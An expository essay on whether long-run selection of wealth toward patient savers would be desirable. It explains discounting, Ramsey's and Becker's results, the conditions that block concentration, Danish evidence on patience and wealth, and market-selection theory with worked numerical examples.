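# Whether long-run selection for patient agents would be an improvement

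## The question and the measures of patience it needs

Patience, in economics, is a willingness to count later benefits almost as heavily as present ones. In many economic models, more patient people let their savings grow and, given enough time, own nearly everything. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, suggested in 1928 that the thriftiest would end up with all the capital. Some writers extend the idea and expect the far future to belong to agents with almost no preference for sooner over later. That would greatly change who holds power and what they care about, and it is not obvious whether it would be an improvement.

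A small example shows the difficulty. Two families, the Hardings and the Lowes, start with a million dollars each and the same investments. The Hardings give slightly more weight to how things will go later, for themselves and for their grandchildren, so they spend about $25,000 in the first year, while the Lowes spend about $30,000. Each family passes its outlook on to its descendants. Five centuries later, the Hardings hold roughly twelve times as much as the Lowes. A living Harding would probably say this was a good outcome, but she thinks about time the way her family always has. Nobody has shown that the Lowes' outlook was mistaken. They had more comfortable early decades and are still far richer than when they began, and a Lowe might well think the world is worse for having so few people like them.

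### Pure time preference, patience and neutrality

The two families differ in pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Economists measure it with two equivalent numbers. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which pure time preference shrinks the weight of later benefits. The discount factor, β, is the weight a person gives to a benefit one year ahead relative to the same benefit now, so β = 1/(1 + ρ). A β of 0.98 means a discount rate of about 2%. Discounting compounds every year, so small differences in the rate add up. A person with a 1% discount rate gives a benefit a century away about 37% of the weight of the same benefit today, while a person with a 2% rate gives it about 14%. "Benefit" means a gain in well-being throughout, not a sum of money.

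Patience is a low discount rate. It is distinct from saving a lot, which people also do out of fear or because they already have all they want. A discount rate of zero is temporal neutrality, which means giving equal weight to equal benefits whenever they occur. A temporally neutral person therefore gives today's pleasures the same weight as tomorrow's. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets out the usual case for neutrality, which is impartiality. Curing someone's headache is worth the same whichever year it happens, if the person and the circumstances are the same.

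Describing a person's whole attitude to time with one discount rate is a simplification. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier writers had distinguished several motives. In 1834, John Rae listed the wish to leave something to others, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, and the excitement of a pleasure within reach. Samuelson thought it arbitrary to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of well-being, and he denied that his measure had any link to welfare. Other economists still soon adopted the model as a standard for public policy.

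### Other reasons to favour the present

A person with no pure time preference may still choose the earlier of two rewards because she doubts that she will be there for the later one. If the Harding line has a 1% chance each year of dying out, something set aside for the Hardings of a century from now has only about a 37% chance of reaching anyone. A family that faced this risk and cared equally about all its generations would save as if its discount rate were 1%. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends building such probabilities into the discount rate when comparing policies, with human extinction as the standard example. He accepts that this discounts for something that goes along with time, not for time itself.

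She may also expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will do less for her. Curvature, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. With γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much from one more dollar; with γ = 2, a quarter as much. Greaves's survey centers on the Ramsey equation, r = ρ + γg, which combines this effect with pure time preference, ρ (Greaves writes δ for ρ and η for γ). Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, and r is the return a project must earn to be worth the sacrifice.

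The two terms are easy to confuse. Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply over how much to spend on preventing climate change, and Greaves attributes nearly all of the disagreement to their overall discount rates, 1.4% and 5% respectively. Their rates of pure time preference were 0.1% and 1%, so about three quarters of the gap between their overall rates came from growth and curvature rather than patience.

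Investment returns are the last of these reasons. Someone who can earn more than about 7.2% a year can prefer $100 now to $200 in ten years without being impatient, because she could invest the $100 and have more than $200 by then. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such opportunity costs should be counted as costs, not as a discount for time, because delay does not always carry them. His example was an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. People can't reinvest their enjoyment of the countryside, so enjoying it later may carry no opportunity cost.

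All this makes pure time preference hard to observe. Frederick and colleagues collected some forty studies and found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity, with no sign that the estimates were converging. One of the better studies used a real decision: when the US armed forces were shrinking, they offered more than 60,000 people either a lump sum or a series of yearly payments. The lump sum was the better deal only for someone who discounted money at more than about 17.5% a year, at a time when the interest rate was 7%. More than half the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took it. That looks like great impatience, though the yearly payments had no protection against inflation, and some of those who took the cash may have had debts to clear. Another study produced rates between 9% and 60%, but Frederick and colleagues thought that no pure time preference might remain after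 accounting for the other reasons for discounting.

### Steady discounting and present bias

The Hardings and the Lowes both discount steadily, meaning that a year's delay reduces a benefit's weight by the same proportion whether the delay begins today or in fifty years. A steady discounter may be very impatient, but she does not change her plans merely because time has passed.

Many people reverse their own plans when a reward becomes immediate. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. Both choices offer $10 more for waiting one more day, so no steady discount rate fits both. Present bias, which is extra weight on the immediate moment, can explain them. Suppose the person counts anything that is not immediate at 80% of its value and otherwise ignores a day's delay. A month ahead, the two sums count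 as $80 and $88, so she chooses to wait for the $110. When the day arrives, they count as $100 and $88, so she takes the $100.

Present bias seems to belong mostly to short delays. Across the studies that Frederick and colleagues gathered, measured discount rates fell as the delay grew longer, but the pattern disappeared once they excluded studies with horizons of a year or less. A single steady rate is therefore a tolerable first description for questions about centuries. The two traits still need to be distinguished, because removing one would leave the other unchanged. A present-biased family would save less than it meant to, so it would lose ground to the Hardings and its members would regret having saved so little. The Lowes spend what they planned to spend and have no such regret.

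### How fast a saver's wealth grows

Take a saver who earns a fixed and certain return r, discounts steadily, and plans indefinitely far ahead, as a family might. If her plan is the best available, she cannot gain by moving a dollar of spending from this year to the next. The dollar she holds back becomes 1 + r dollars. She counts what they buy at the weight β, because it comes a year later, and at a lower value again if she will be consuming more by then. When the gain from waiting exactly balances the loss, her consumption grows each year by the factor

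((1 + r)β)^(1/γ),

a result that Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* sets out in full. For small rates this is very nearly a growth rate of

(r − ρ)/γ.

The top line is the return on waiting, less what impatience takes off it. The division by γ is there because a saver with high curvature sees little point in being much richer later than she is now, and so keeps her spending more even. She spends the same fraction of her wealth every year, about r − (r − ρ)/γ, which means that her wealth grows at the same rate as her consumption. (Wealth in this sense includes the present value of future earnings.)

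Suppose both families earn a 4% return and have a curvature of 2, but the Hardings have a discount rate of 1% and the Lowes have one of 2%.

| | Hardings | Lowes |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (ρ) | 1% | 2% |
| Yearly growth of wealth | 1.5% | 1% |
| Share of wealth spent each year | 2.5% | 3% |
| Wealth after 100 years | $4.5 million | $2.7 million |
| Wealth after 500 years | $1.8 billion | $148 million |
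| Wealth after 1,000 years | $3.3 trillion | $22 billion |

The Lowes live better for about the first 36 years, after which the Hardings always spend more. Neither family ever gets poorer, because that would take a discount rate above the return. Johns Hopkins University's *The Envelope Condition and the Perfect Foresight CRRA Model* uses a β of 0.96, a return of 4% and curvature of 2. With those values, a family spends slightly more than its wealth earns, so its wealth shrinks by a little under 0.1% a year.

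The rule holds only while the growth rate stays below r. A temporally neutral family with curvature of 2 meets this condition. It grows at 2% a year and spends 2%, so neutrality does not mean putting off enjoyment for ever. With curvature of 1, the same family would grow at the full 4% and spend nothing, and it would have no best plan, since it could improve on any plan by waiting longer. Some economists have taken such results as proof that rational people must discount the future. Frederick and colleagues answer that the proof unrealistically assumes that people live for ever and that the value of extra consumption hardly falls as they get richer.

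A more practical reason to treat the bottom rows of the table as only an illustration is that the rule takes the return r as given, whereas a family that came to own most of the world's capital would probably drive it down.

### Selection without persuasion

The average discount rate, weighted by each family's wealth, starts at 1.5%. After five hundred years the Hardings hold about 92% of the total wealth, and the average has dropped to just under 1.1%, though nobody in the story has changed their mind. This is selection, which is a change in who holds wealth or influence caused by differences in growth or reproduction rather than by persuasion.

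An identity due to the population geneticist George Price makes the distinction exact. As Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it, any change in the average of a trait z is the sum of two terms:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

Here z is a family's discount rate and w is the factor by which its share of total wealth has changed. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is negative when families with low discount rates gain share. The second term is the average change in discount rate within each family (Δz), weighted by w. It covers everything other than selection, including learning and argument, and is zero for the Hardings and the Lowes. If the Lowes had read some philosophy in the second century and cut their discount rate to 1%, the average discount rate would also have fallen, but through the second term. The equation is true by definition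 and predicts nothing, but it is useful for sorting changes that have already happened.

Distinguishing the two processes matters because they can produce the same trend. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations in three ways, and in each the songs became steadily simpler. In the first, learners chose singers with simple songs, which is selection. In the second, they chose teachers at random and simplified the songs by forgetting parts of them. In the third, they preferred singers with the most complicated songs, but forgetting outweighed the preference. The three curves are almost the same. A society that has grown more patient may likewise have gone through selection for patience, good schooling, or schooling strong enough to overcome selection against patience.

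The difference also affects how strong the outcome is as evidence. If the Lowes had adopted the Hardings' view after thinking it over, their agreement would be some evidence for it. Selection produces no such agreement, and leaves people who would have objected with less money.

### What the judgement depends on

The descendant's question therefore has several parts, starting with the factual ones. Wealth has to end up with the most patient savers even outside a model with a fixed return and no bad luck. Patience also has to be the reason, since the growth rule depends on curvature too. With a γ of 1, a Lowe's wealth would grow at 2% a year and overtake the Hardings' without the Lowe becoming any more patient. Children have to resemble their parents closely enough for the advantage to build up over generations, and the result has to carry over from families to whatever agents populate the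 far future.

Even if all of that holds, whether the change would be an improvement remains open. A Harding's approval proves little when selection has filled the world with Hardings, so one must first decide whose reflection should judge the change, and how well informed and unhurried that reflection must be. One can then test the two verdicts people are most likely to reach: that the spread of patience corrects a mistake about time, and that it throws away something valuable in the enjoyment of the present.

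## Checking whether wealth ends up with the most patient savers

### Two savers and one rate of return

The Hardings and the Lowes began with equal fortunes, but given time, patience can also overcome a very poor start. Suppose two savers earn the same return every year and have a curvature of 1, which economists call logarithmic utility. A saver with this utility and a discount factor of β spends the fraction 1 − β of her wealth each year, whatever the return. The patient saver has a discount factor of 0.98, so she spends 2% of her wealth and keeps 98%. The impatient saver has a discount factor of 0.96 and keeps 96%. At the start, the patient saver holds only 1% of their combined wealth.

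Each year the patient saver's wealth grows by the factor 0.98(1 + r) and the other's by 0.96(1 + r). Dividing one by the other removes the return, which leaves

patient wealth ÷ impatient wealth after t years = (1/99) × (0.98/0.96)^t.

The fraction 0.98/0.96 is about 1.0208, so the patient saver gains a little over 2% a year on the other. They draw level when the compounded gain reaches 99:

t = ln 99 ÷ ln(0.98/0.96) = 4.595 ÷ 0.02062 ≈ 223 years.

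To hold 99% of the total, she must increase her wealth relative to the rest by another factor of 99, which takes another 223 years, or about 446 in all. Her share grows slowly at first, reaching 7% after one century, 38% after two and 83% after three.

The size of the return does not affect these dates, but curvature and the gap in patience do. If both savers have a curvature of 2, every date doubles. If their discount factors are 0.98 and 0.979, the more patient one needs about 4,500 years to catch up. This kind of selection would therefore remove strong impatience long before it separated two very patient families.

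### Ramsey's two classes

Most of Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) is about how much a nation ought to save. Ramsey thought discounting later enjoyments was indefensible, but he accepted that families do so at different rates, and he worked out the consequences on the last two pages.

Ramsey imagined families that live forever in an economy with a fixed amount of labour. The economy's income depends on its capital, and the interest rate is the extra income from one more unit of capital. He assumed that anyone with enough income could reach the greatest possible satisfaction, which he called bliss, and that nobody could live on less than a subsistence income. He then asked what this economy would look like once everyone's spending had stopped changing. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate keeps raising its spending and can stop only at bliss, while one whose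 discount rate is above the interest rate keeps cutting its spending and can stop only at subsistence. Society would end up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level."

In Ramsey's version, every family with a discount rate below the interest rate reaches bliss, so the most patient family does not end up with everything. Families at bliss have no use for more wealth, which keeps the most patient from accumulating at the expense of other patient families.

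Ramsey also saw that the result depends on people caring about their heirs. In a variant of the model, people start their working lives with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people still own more on average, and some impatient people spend much of their lives in debt. But each generation starts with nothing, so no class of families grows steadily richer than the rest.

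### Becker's proof

The economist Robert Becker gave the conjecture its modern form in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). His households have different, unchanging discount rates, earn wages, and may not borrow. They have no bliss point, so the most patient never lose their reason to save merely by being rich. Suen (2012), in *Time Preference and the Distributions of Wealth and Income*, explains the mechanism, which works as follows for the Hardings, with their discount rate of 1%, and the Lowes, with 2%:

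1. As the growth rule implies, a household's wealth grows when the return is above its discount rate, shrinks when it is below, and stays constant only when the two are equal.
2. Everyone earns the same return, which falls as capital builds up, because each additional machine or building adds less to output than the one before.
3. Suppose the return starts at 4%. Both families save, and their saving drives it down. Below 2% the Lowes begin to live off their capital, but the Hardings go on saving until the return reaches 1%.
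4. At 1% the Hardings are content to hold what they have. The Lowes still find the return too low to be worth waiting for, so they run their capital down to zero and live on their wages from then on.

The Lowes' wages would probably be higher than in a less patient society, because workers produce more when they have more capital to work with. They would be much worse off under full automation, which would eliminate wages.

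Becker's proof covers only the resting point, not whether an economy starting elsewhere would get there. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, answered that question for a model in which time runs continuously, as in Ramsey's own. They proved that the economy approaches a single resting point from any start, and that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time. Their results differ sharply from three decades of work on models that divide time into separate periods, such as years, so the strongest form of the result depends partly on a technical choice about how to represent time.

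The Lowes lose all their capital by a definite date, while the impatient saver in the arithmetic above always kept a small share of the total. The results differ because "wealth" in that example included the value of all future earnings as well as capital. A Lowe who has little capital left but a lifetime of wages ahead would like to spend some of those wages early. He can't borrow, so he spends the last of his capital instead.

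Mitra and Sorger also proved that these outcomes are efficient, meaning that no other arrangement would make one household better off without making another worse off. Hayashi (2020), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, accepts that models of this kind have efficient outcomes but doubts that efficiency is enough. If a household is one very long-lived person, the impatient have chosen to have their good years first. But if it is a family, the later Lowes have no capital because of their ancestors' preferences, and nobody chooses which family or generation to be born into.

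### When the impatient can borrow

Becker's ban on borrowing protects the Lowes. In 1982, Truman Bewley studied an economy without the ban and found that the consumption of impatient people falls to the subsistence level. If there is no minimum level of consumption, they end up consuming nothing and using their wages to service their debts, as Becker and Boyd (2002) put it in *Recursive Utility*.

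Suppose the Lowes earn $50,000 a year forever and the interest rate has settled at 1%. Their future wages are then worth $5 million today, and they can borrow against them. Because their discount rate is 2%, their best plan, which every generation follows, is to spend heavily at first and a little less each year. With a curvature of 2, their spending falls by about 0.5% a year, halving roughly every 139 years, while their debt climbs towards $5 million, on which the yearly interest would equal their entire $50,000 wage.

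This is far-fetched for real families, since a lender would have to collect from the wages of people not yet born, and most legal systems do not make children pay their parents' debts out of their own earnings. Becker's version therefore describes families better, while Bewley's fits a borrower that lasts indefinitely and can bind its successors, such as a state borrowing against future taxes.

### Conditions that stop the concentration

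Economists have found many ways to avoid Becker's result, partly because it looks so unlike any actual society. Each way makes a particular step in the argument for it fail.

One assumption is that a household's discount rate never changes. Hirofumi Uzawa proposed in 1968 that people become more impatient as they consume more, and Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey used a similar assumption in 1984. Suppose the Hardings' discount rate is 1% plus half a percentage point for every $100,000 they spend in a year, and the Lowes' is 2% plus the same addition. If the return is 3%, the Hardings stop accumulating when they spend $400,000 a year and the Lowes when they spend $200,000. Both discount rates then equal the return, which couldn't happen if the two rates were fixed at different levels, and both families keep their capital.

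The psychology behind this is doubtful. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), in *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth*, object that people show no tendency to accumulate less as they grow richer. Hayashi finds it more natural to assume, as Irving Fisher did in 1930, that rich people are more patient, which tends to push families further apart. In Hayashi's own model, families can pay to become more patient, for instance through education, and their patience decays if they stop paying. Families that start with enough patience and capital invest in both and grow steadily richer, while the others stop investing in patience and decline. This again produces two classes, but a family's starting wealth now helps determine which one it joins. Part of the change in average patience would also come from changes within families rather than from selection.

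Progressive taxes undermine the step in the argument that assumes everyone faces the same return. Suppose capital earns 3% before tax, and the tax takes two thirds of any extra income the rich Hardings earn from it but only one third of the Lowes'. The Hardings keep 1% and the Lowes 2%. Each family's after-tax return equals its own discount rate, so neither has a reason to save more or to run down its capital. Pierre-Daniel Sarte showed in 1997 that a progressive tax can keep wealth spread out in this way. According to Suen, a version of Sarte's model fitted to data reproduces the distribution of income in the United States. A flat tax would not have this effect, because it lowers both families' returns equally. The progressive tax also protects the Lowes only while it lasts, which matters for forecasts about the distant future.

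A very large owner might limit its saving even without a tax. Becker assumes that households take the return as given, but a family with most of the world's capital would notice that its own saving lowers the return. Gerhard Sorger showed in 2002 that Becker's result does not hold for savers who take this into account. The Hardings would stop saving while the return was still above 1%, and if the return was still 2% or more at that point, the Lowes would have no reason to sell.

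In Suen's own model, the last step doesn't happen: the impatient don't run their capital down to nothing, because households value wealth for itself, perhaps for the status it brings. If the return is 1.5%, a Lowe with a discount rate of 2% would normally spend down his capital, but he keeps some of it if the satisfaction of owning it makes up the half-point difference. The patient still own more, but the stronger the taste for wealth, the more equal the distribution becomes.

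Andolfatto and Redekop drop the assumption that a family's discount rate never changes. In their model, a fixed fraction of people die each year, and each leaves the family fortune to an heir whose patience is drawn at random. A patient person who lives long enough can retire on her investments, but her heir may be a spendthrift. People in the model care only about their own lifetimes, so the risk of death means they must be more patient to accumulate wealth. With a return of 4% and a 2% yearly chance of dying, only someone with a discount factor above about 0.981 accumulates wealth, whereas an immortal would need only 0.962. More patient people are still richer on average at any moment. But because every heir's patience is drawn from the same distribution, the population never becomes more patient, and a patient person's advantage lasts only until the fortune passes to a less patient heir.

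Population growth can have a similar effect. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy in which newcomers keep arriving with no capital and existing households do not plan for them. Under fairly standard assumptions about production and preferences, this economy has exactly one steady state in per-capita terms. In it, either the most patient own all the capital, as in Becker's model, or some less patient people own capital too. Because the newcomers need capital to work with, the most patient have to keep accumulating it, which they will do only if the return stays above their discount rate. If the return stays high enough, saving is worthwhile for less patient people too.

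Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the first kind of resting point to the second. The reason is easiest to see for debt, which gives savers something to hold besides productive capital. They will hold the extra assets only at a higher return, and that return may be high enough to make the less patient save. Even a tax on wages can help some of the less patient become owners of capital, although it falls on people who live on wages.

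Under most of these exceptions, the patient still end up richer than the rest but don't own everything. That would still shift influence towards them, though much less than Becker's result suggests. Temptation can reverse the order. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes a model in which people differ both in their discount factors and in how strongly they feel tempted to consume at once. The most patient person in this model may end up consuming less than others who feel little temptation.

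### Whether patient people are richer today

Theorists often test such models by checking whether they reproduce the actual distribution of wealth. Suen reports that standard models without differences in patience put too little wealth in the hands of the richest, and that adding such differences helps considerably. But a better fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Andolfatto and Redekop believe they could match any distribution of wealth just by adjusting how patience is spread across the population, and a theory that could fit any distribution gets little support from fitting the actual one. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) also lists other main explanations of very unequal wealth besides lasting differences in discount factors, such as families passing down fortunes.

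The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured people's patience and looked up their wealth in tax records. They invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen as children. In February 2015, 3,620 of them completed an online experiment with real money. Participants had ten blocks of points, worth about $4 each, and chose how many to receive in eight weeks and how many in sixteen. Each block they postponed grew by between 5% and 25%, depending on the round. The researchers measured patience as the average share of blocks postponed over five rounds. The tax records rely on reports from banks, employers and other third parties.

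In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third of participants ranked on average six or seven percentiles higher in wealth among people their age than the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about the same. The gap between people with the richest and poorest parents was about twice as large.

The highest possible patience score was associated with wealth 11.4 percentiles higher than the lowest possible score, or about $33,000 more on average. Patient people might be richer for reasons other than saving, such as longer education or wealthier parents, so Epper and colleagues added 70 control variables covering education, income, school grades, willingness to take risks, the participants' own wealth at 18 and their parents' wealth. The difference fell to 8.5 percentiles, three quarters of its original size. It disappeared among people with less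 than a month's income in ready money. This would be expected if impatient people spend until they can borrow no more, because people at that limit end up with similar wealth however impatient they are.

Wealth might also make people patient. To check this, the researchers used a 1973 survey that asked 2,548 Danes aged about 18 to 21 to choose between a job with average pay from the start and jobs with low pay at first and high pay later. About three decades later, those who chose the longest wait for high pay ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth than those who wanted average pay at once. With controls, the gap was 3.2 percentiles. This makes it less likely that wealth in middle age explains the patience, but the survey question is crude. A student with rich parents can more easily afford several years of low pay, and the researchers could not control for parental wealth because the records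 for that generation do not identify most people's parents.

Nobody can assign patience to people at random, and some trait that the controls miss may make people both patient and rich. Epper and colleagues therefore call their evidence that patience raises wealth through saving only suggestive. Patience on its own accounts for only about 1% of the variation in people's wealth rank. A small, steady advantage can matter a great deal over centuries, but only if it lasts, and the records follow individuals for just fifteen years.

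The experiment also provides little evidence about the differences that matter most in Becker's model. The discount rates estimated from people's choices averaged between 39% and 51% a year, far too high to describe anyone building a family fortune. Epper and colleagues rely on how the experiment ranks people, not on the rates themselves. But the smallest reward for waiting was equivalent to about 32% a year, and 19% of the participants postponed everything in all five rounds. Those participants all have the same score, and a Harding and a Lowe would probably both have been among them.

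## Identifying the trait that competition actually rewards

A fortune grows at the rate of return its owner earns, less the share she consumes. Patience reduces the share she consumes, but so do fear, frugal habits and having little to spend money on. The return depends on skill, luck and willingness to take risks. Someone who saw only how fast fortunes grew could not tell a very patient saver from a shrewd investor of ordinary patience.

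Economists call this competition market selection, and the original idea did not involve patience. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which behave as if they were maximising profits will prosper and expand, while others lose their resources. Other economists extended the idea to investors, arguing that people with good forecasts take money from people with bad ones until accurate investors own nearly everything and set the prices. Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that the argument sounded so convincing that for a long time nobody checked it formally. When economists did, they found that patience can make up for an investor's bad forecasts.

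### The cost of a mistaken belief

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich* (Blume and Easley, 2006) provides the central result. It assumes that markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on or insure against every possible event, and that the economy's total income stays within fixed limits, neither growing forever nor dwindling to nothing. Under these assumptions, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, meaning whose consumption does not shrink to zero. Attitudes to risk make no difference.

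For events that repeat independently, such as coin tosses, an investor's survival index is

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum measures the error in her beliefs and is zero only if they are exactly right. Any investor whose index is lower than another's eventually vanishes.

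To see where the index comes from, take the savers from the earlier arithmetic, with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.96 and a curvature of 1. Someone tosses a fair coin every year, and the savers can buy claims that pay out on heads and claims that pay out on tails. A saver with a curvature of 1 divides her savings between the two in proportion to the probabilities she believes. The impatient saver knows the coin is fair, but the patient one is convinced that it lands heads 60% of the time. They pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when one divides her wealth by his, just as the return did before. Her wealth relative to his therefore changes each year by a factor of

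- (0.98 × 0.6) ÷ (0.96 × 0.5) = 1.225 after heads;
- (0.98 × 0.4) ÷ (0.96 × 0.5) ≈ 0.817 after tails.

After one head and one tail, she has gained 0.04% on him. With correct beliefs she would have gained 4.2%. Her greater patience raises her index by ln(0.98/0.96), or about 0.0206 a year, and her mistake lowers it by about 0.0204. If she believed the probability of heads was 0.601, she would vanish instead of him.

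Her remaining lead would hardly show. A single toss moves the logarithm of the wealth ratio by about 0.2, roughly a thousand times her average yearly gain. Good and bad luck partly cancel over time while the average gain keeps adding up, but the gain takes nearly a million years to outweigh a typical run of luck. If the two indices were exactly equal, neither saver would ever vanish, and each would at times own almost everything.

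Accuracy alone determines who survives only when investors are equally patient. In a 2000 paper, Alvaro Sandroni assumed equal discount factors and found that every survivor makes accurate forecasts. When discount factors differ, the survivor can be permanently wrong, and market prices can be wrong too because they come to reflect the survivor's beliefs. If the patient saver owned everything, claims on heads would cost one and a half times as much as claims on tails, even though the coin is fair.

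The index describes people whose beliefs never change, even after watching a fair coin for centuries. Learning softens the result. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) studies two investors with the same discount rate and curvature. One always knows how fast the economy will grow on average, while the other's forecasts are off by an amount that varies over time. The mistaken investor's share of consumption goes to zero only if her squared errors add up without limit, so she keeps a share for good if her errors fade quickly enough.

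Learning slowly is still a handicap among equally patient investors. Blume and Easley show that if two such investors both eventually learn the truth, the one who starts with more unknown quantities to estimate vanishes. But this disadvantage grows only with the logarithm of time, while the advantage of greater patience grows in proportion to time. Over a thousand years, one extra unknown quantity lowers the logarithm of an investor's relative wealth by roughly 3.5, while having a discount factor of 0.98 against a rival's 0.96 raises it by more than 20. Greater patience can therefore make up for slow learning, but it may not make up for a mistake that the investor never corrects.

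*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) leaves consumption out of its model, so patience plays no part and investors differ only in how they learn. Some are Bayesians, who start with a list of possible models of the market and shift their confidence between them as evidence comes in. Others use algorithms that adjust their portfolios in response to past results and guarantee a small "regret", which is the shortfall from the best fixed portfolio in hindsight. An investor survives only if her regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount. Computer scientists would normally consider an algorithm successful if its regret grew with the logarithm of time, but such an algorithm does not survive against a Bayesian whose list includes the true model. If the list omits the true model, or the Bayesian makes tiny random errors in updating, the algorithm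 wins.

### When the economy grows

Once total income can grow without limit, curvature matters too. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, derives an index for this case, in which the lowest value survives because it starts from discount rates rather than discount factors. In the notation used here, it is

ρ + γg + ½(e/σ)²,

where g is the economy's average growth rate, e is the investor's error in forecasting it, and σ measures how much growth typically varies from year to year. The first two terms add up to the required return in the Ramsey equation. Among investors with accurate beliefs, the survivor is therefore the one who will accept the lowest return.

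The winner need not be the most patient. Suppose the Hardings have a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 2, while the Lowes have a discount rate of 2% and a curvature of 1. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the Hardings' index is 5% and the Lowes' is 4%. The Lowes are less patient, but their lower index means they end up with everything. At 1% growth the families tie, and below that the Hardings win. This is because growth discourages saving most among people with high curvature. Blume and Easley warn against reading curvature as an attitude to risk here, since the same thing happens in an economy without risk.

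Indices of this kind also exist for less standard investors. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), for example, models investors who keep learning and who judge their consumption against a changing standard. It largely confirms that markets favour the more accurate among them.

An index shows who wins but not how soon. When investors differ only in their beliefs, Yan finds that selection is "excessively slow" for realistic values. Majumdar gives a formula in which the speed depends on the square of the error in beliefs. Suppose growth typically varies by 3 percentage points a year and everyone has a curvature of 2. If an investor always overestimates growth by one point, her consumption halves relative to an accurate investor's about every 25 years. If she overestimates it by a quarter of a point, halving takes about 400 years.

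The index can also express an error as an equivalent difference in discount rates. With the same numbers, the one-point error does as much harm as a discount rate 5.6 points higher, but the quarter-point error does only as much as a rate about a third of a point higher. An investor with the smaller error and a discount rate of 1% could therefore outlast an accurate investor with a rate of 1.5%. This fits Yan's other finding that if preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong may come to dominate the market.

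An investor can still affect prices after her share of wealth has almost disappeared, according to earlier work that Majumdar describes, by Leonid Kogan and colleagues among others. A pessimist, for instance, may hold what little she has in claims that pay out in a depression. Because an extra dollar is worth so much in a depression, her opinion of how likely a depression is can still affect today's prices.

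### People who save by mistake

In complete markets, accurate investors can profit from other people's mistakes. If some bets are unavailable, a mistake can be an advantage. Blume and Easley construct an example with two investors who have the same discount factor and a curvature of one half. They can buy only one asset, which doubles their money every period. One investor knows this, while the other believes the asset triples their money.

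With such low curvature, people save more when they expect a higher return. The accurate investor saves a quarter of her wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths of his. Both then receive the true return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half each period, and after ten periods she has less than 2% of their combined wealth. She knows that he is wrong but has no way to bet against him. If people could trade claims on each possible return separately, she could win his money, and his share of the wealth would shrink toward zero instead of hers.

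Optimism helps in this example only because curvature is below 1. With a curvature of 2, people save less when they expect a higher return, so someone who is pessimistic without reason would save the most. In either case, the survivor saves a lot because of a false belief, not because he cares more about the future. An example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay is even less favourable to patience. Investors can trade only money and one risky asset, and an investor who is both accurate and patient loses everything. Markets for events a century away barely exist, so for long-run questions these examples may be more realistic than the complete markets assumed in the main result.

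Mistaken investors can also survive in complete markets if the model puts fewer restrictions on people's preferences. In the models so far, a single number, γ, sets both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to let their consumption vary from year to year. Recursive preferences separate the two. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that accurate and inaccurate investors can then coexist permanently for a broad range of plausible values. In some cases the less accurate investor ends up with nearly all the wealth.

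With an ordinary curvature of 2, the investor who overestimates growth by one point falls behind an accurate investor by about 2.8% a year. Suppose instead that both have a risk aversion of 4 and an elasticity of 1.5, which makes them fairly willing to shift consumption between years. (The elasticity measures how strongly people put off spending when returns rise; with ordinary preferences it is always 1/γ.) The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* then imply that when the overestimating investor is very poor compared with the accurate one, her wealth grows about 1.6% a year faster than his. About 0.4 points of this come from the extra return she earns by holding more of the risky asset. The other 1.2 points come from saving more, because she expects her investments to do better than they will.

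If she becomes very rich, their positions reverse. Her optimism makes the risky asset so expensive that it earns less on average than a safe one. The accurate investor bets against it, which is the main reason his wealth grows about 1.9% a year faster than hers. Neither can drive the other out, even though they have the same discount rate and she is always wrong.

In recent evolutionary models, mistaken investors persist for other reasons. In the simulations of *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), investors interpret the same news in different ways, and every type survives, though with unequal shares of the population. Overconfident investors do better when one outcome is much more likely than the other, because holding extreme beliefs is then an advantage. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether investors of limited rationality persist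 alongside more rational ones depends on how the two types affect each other and on differences in the frictions they face.

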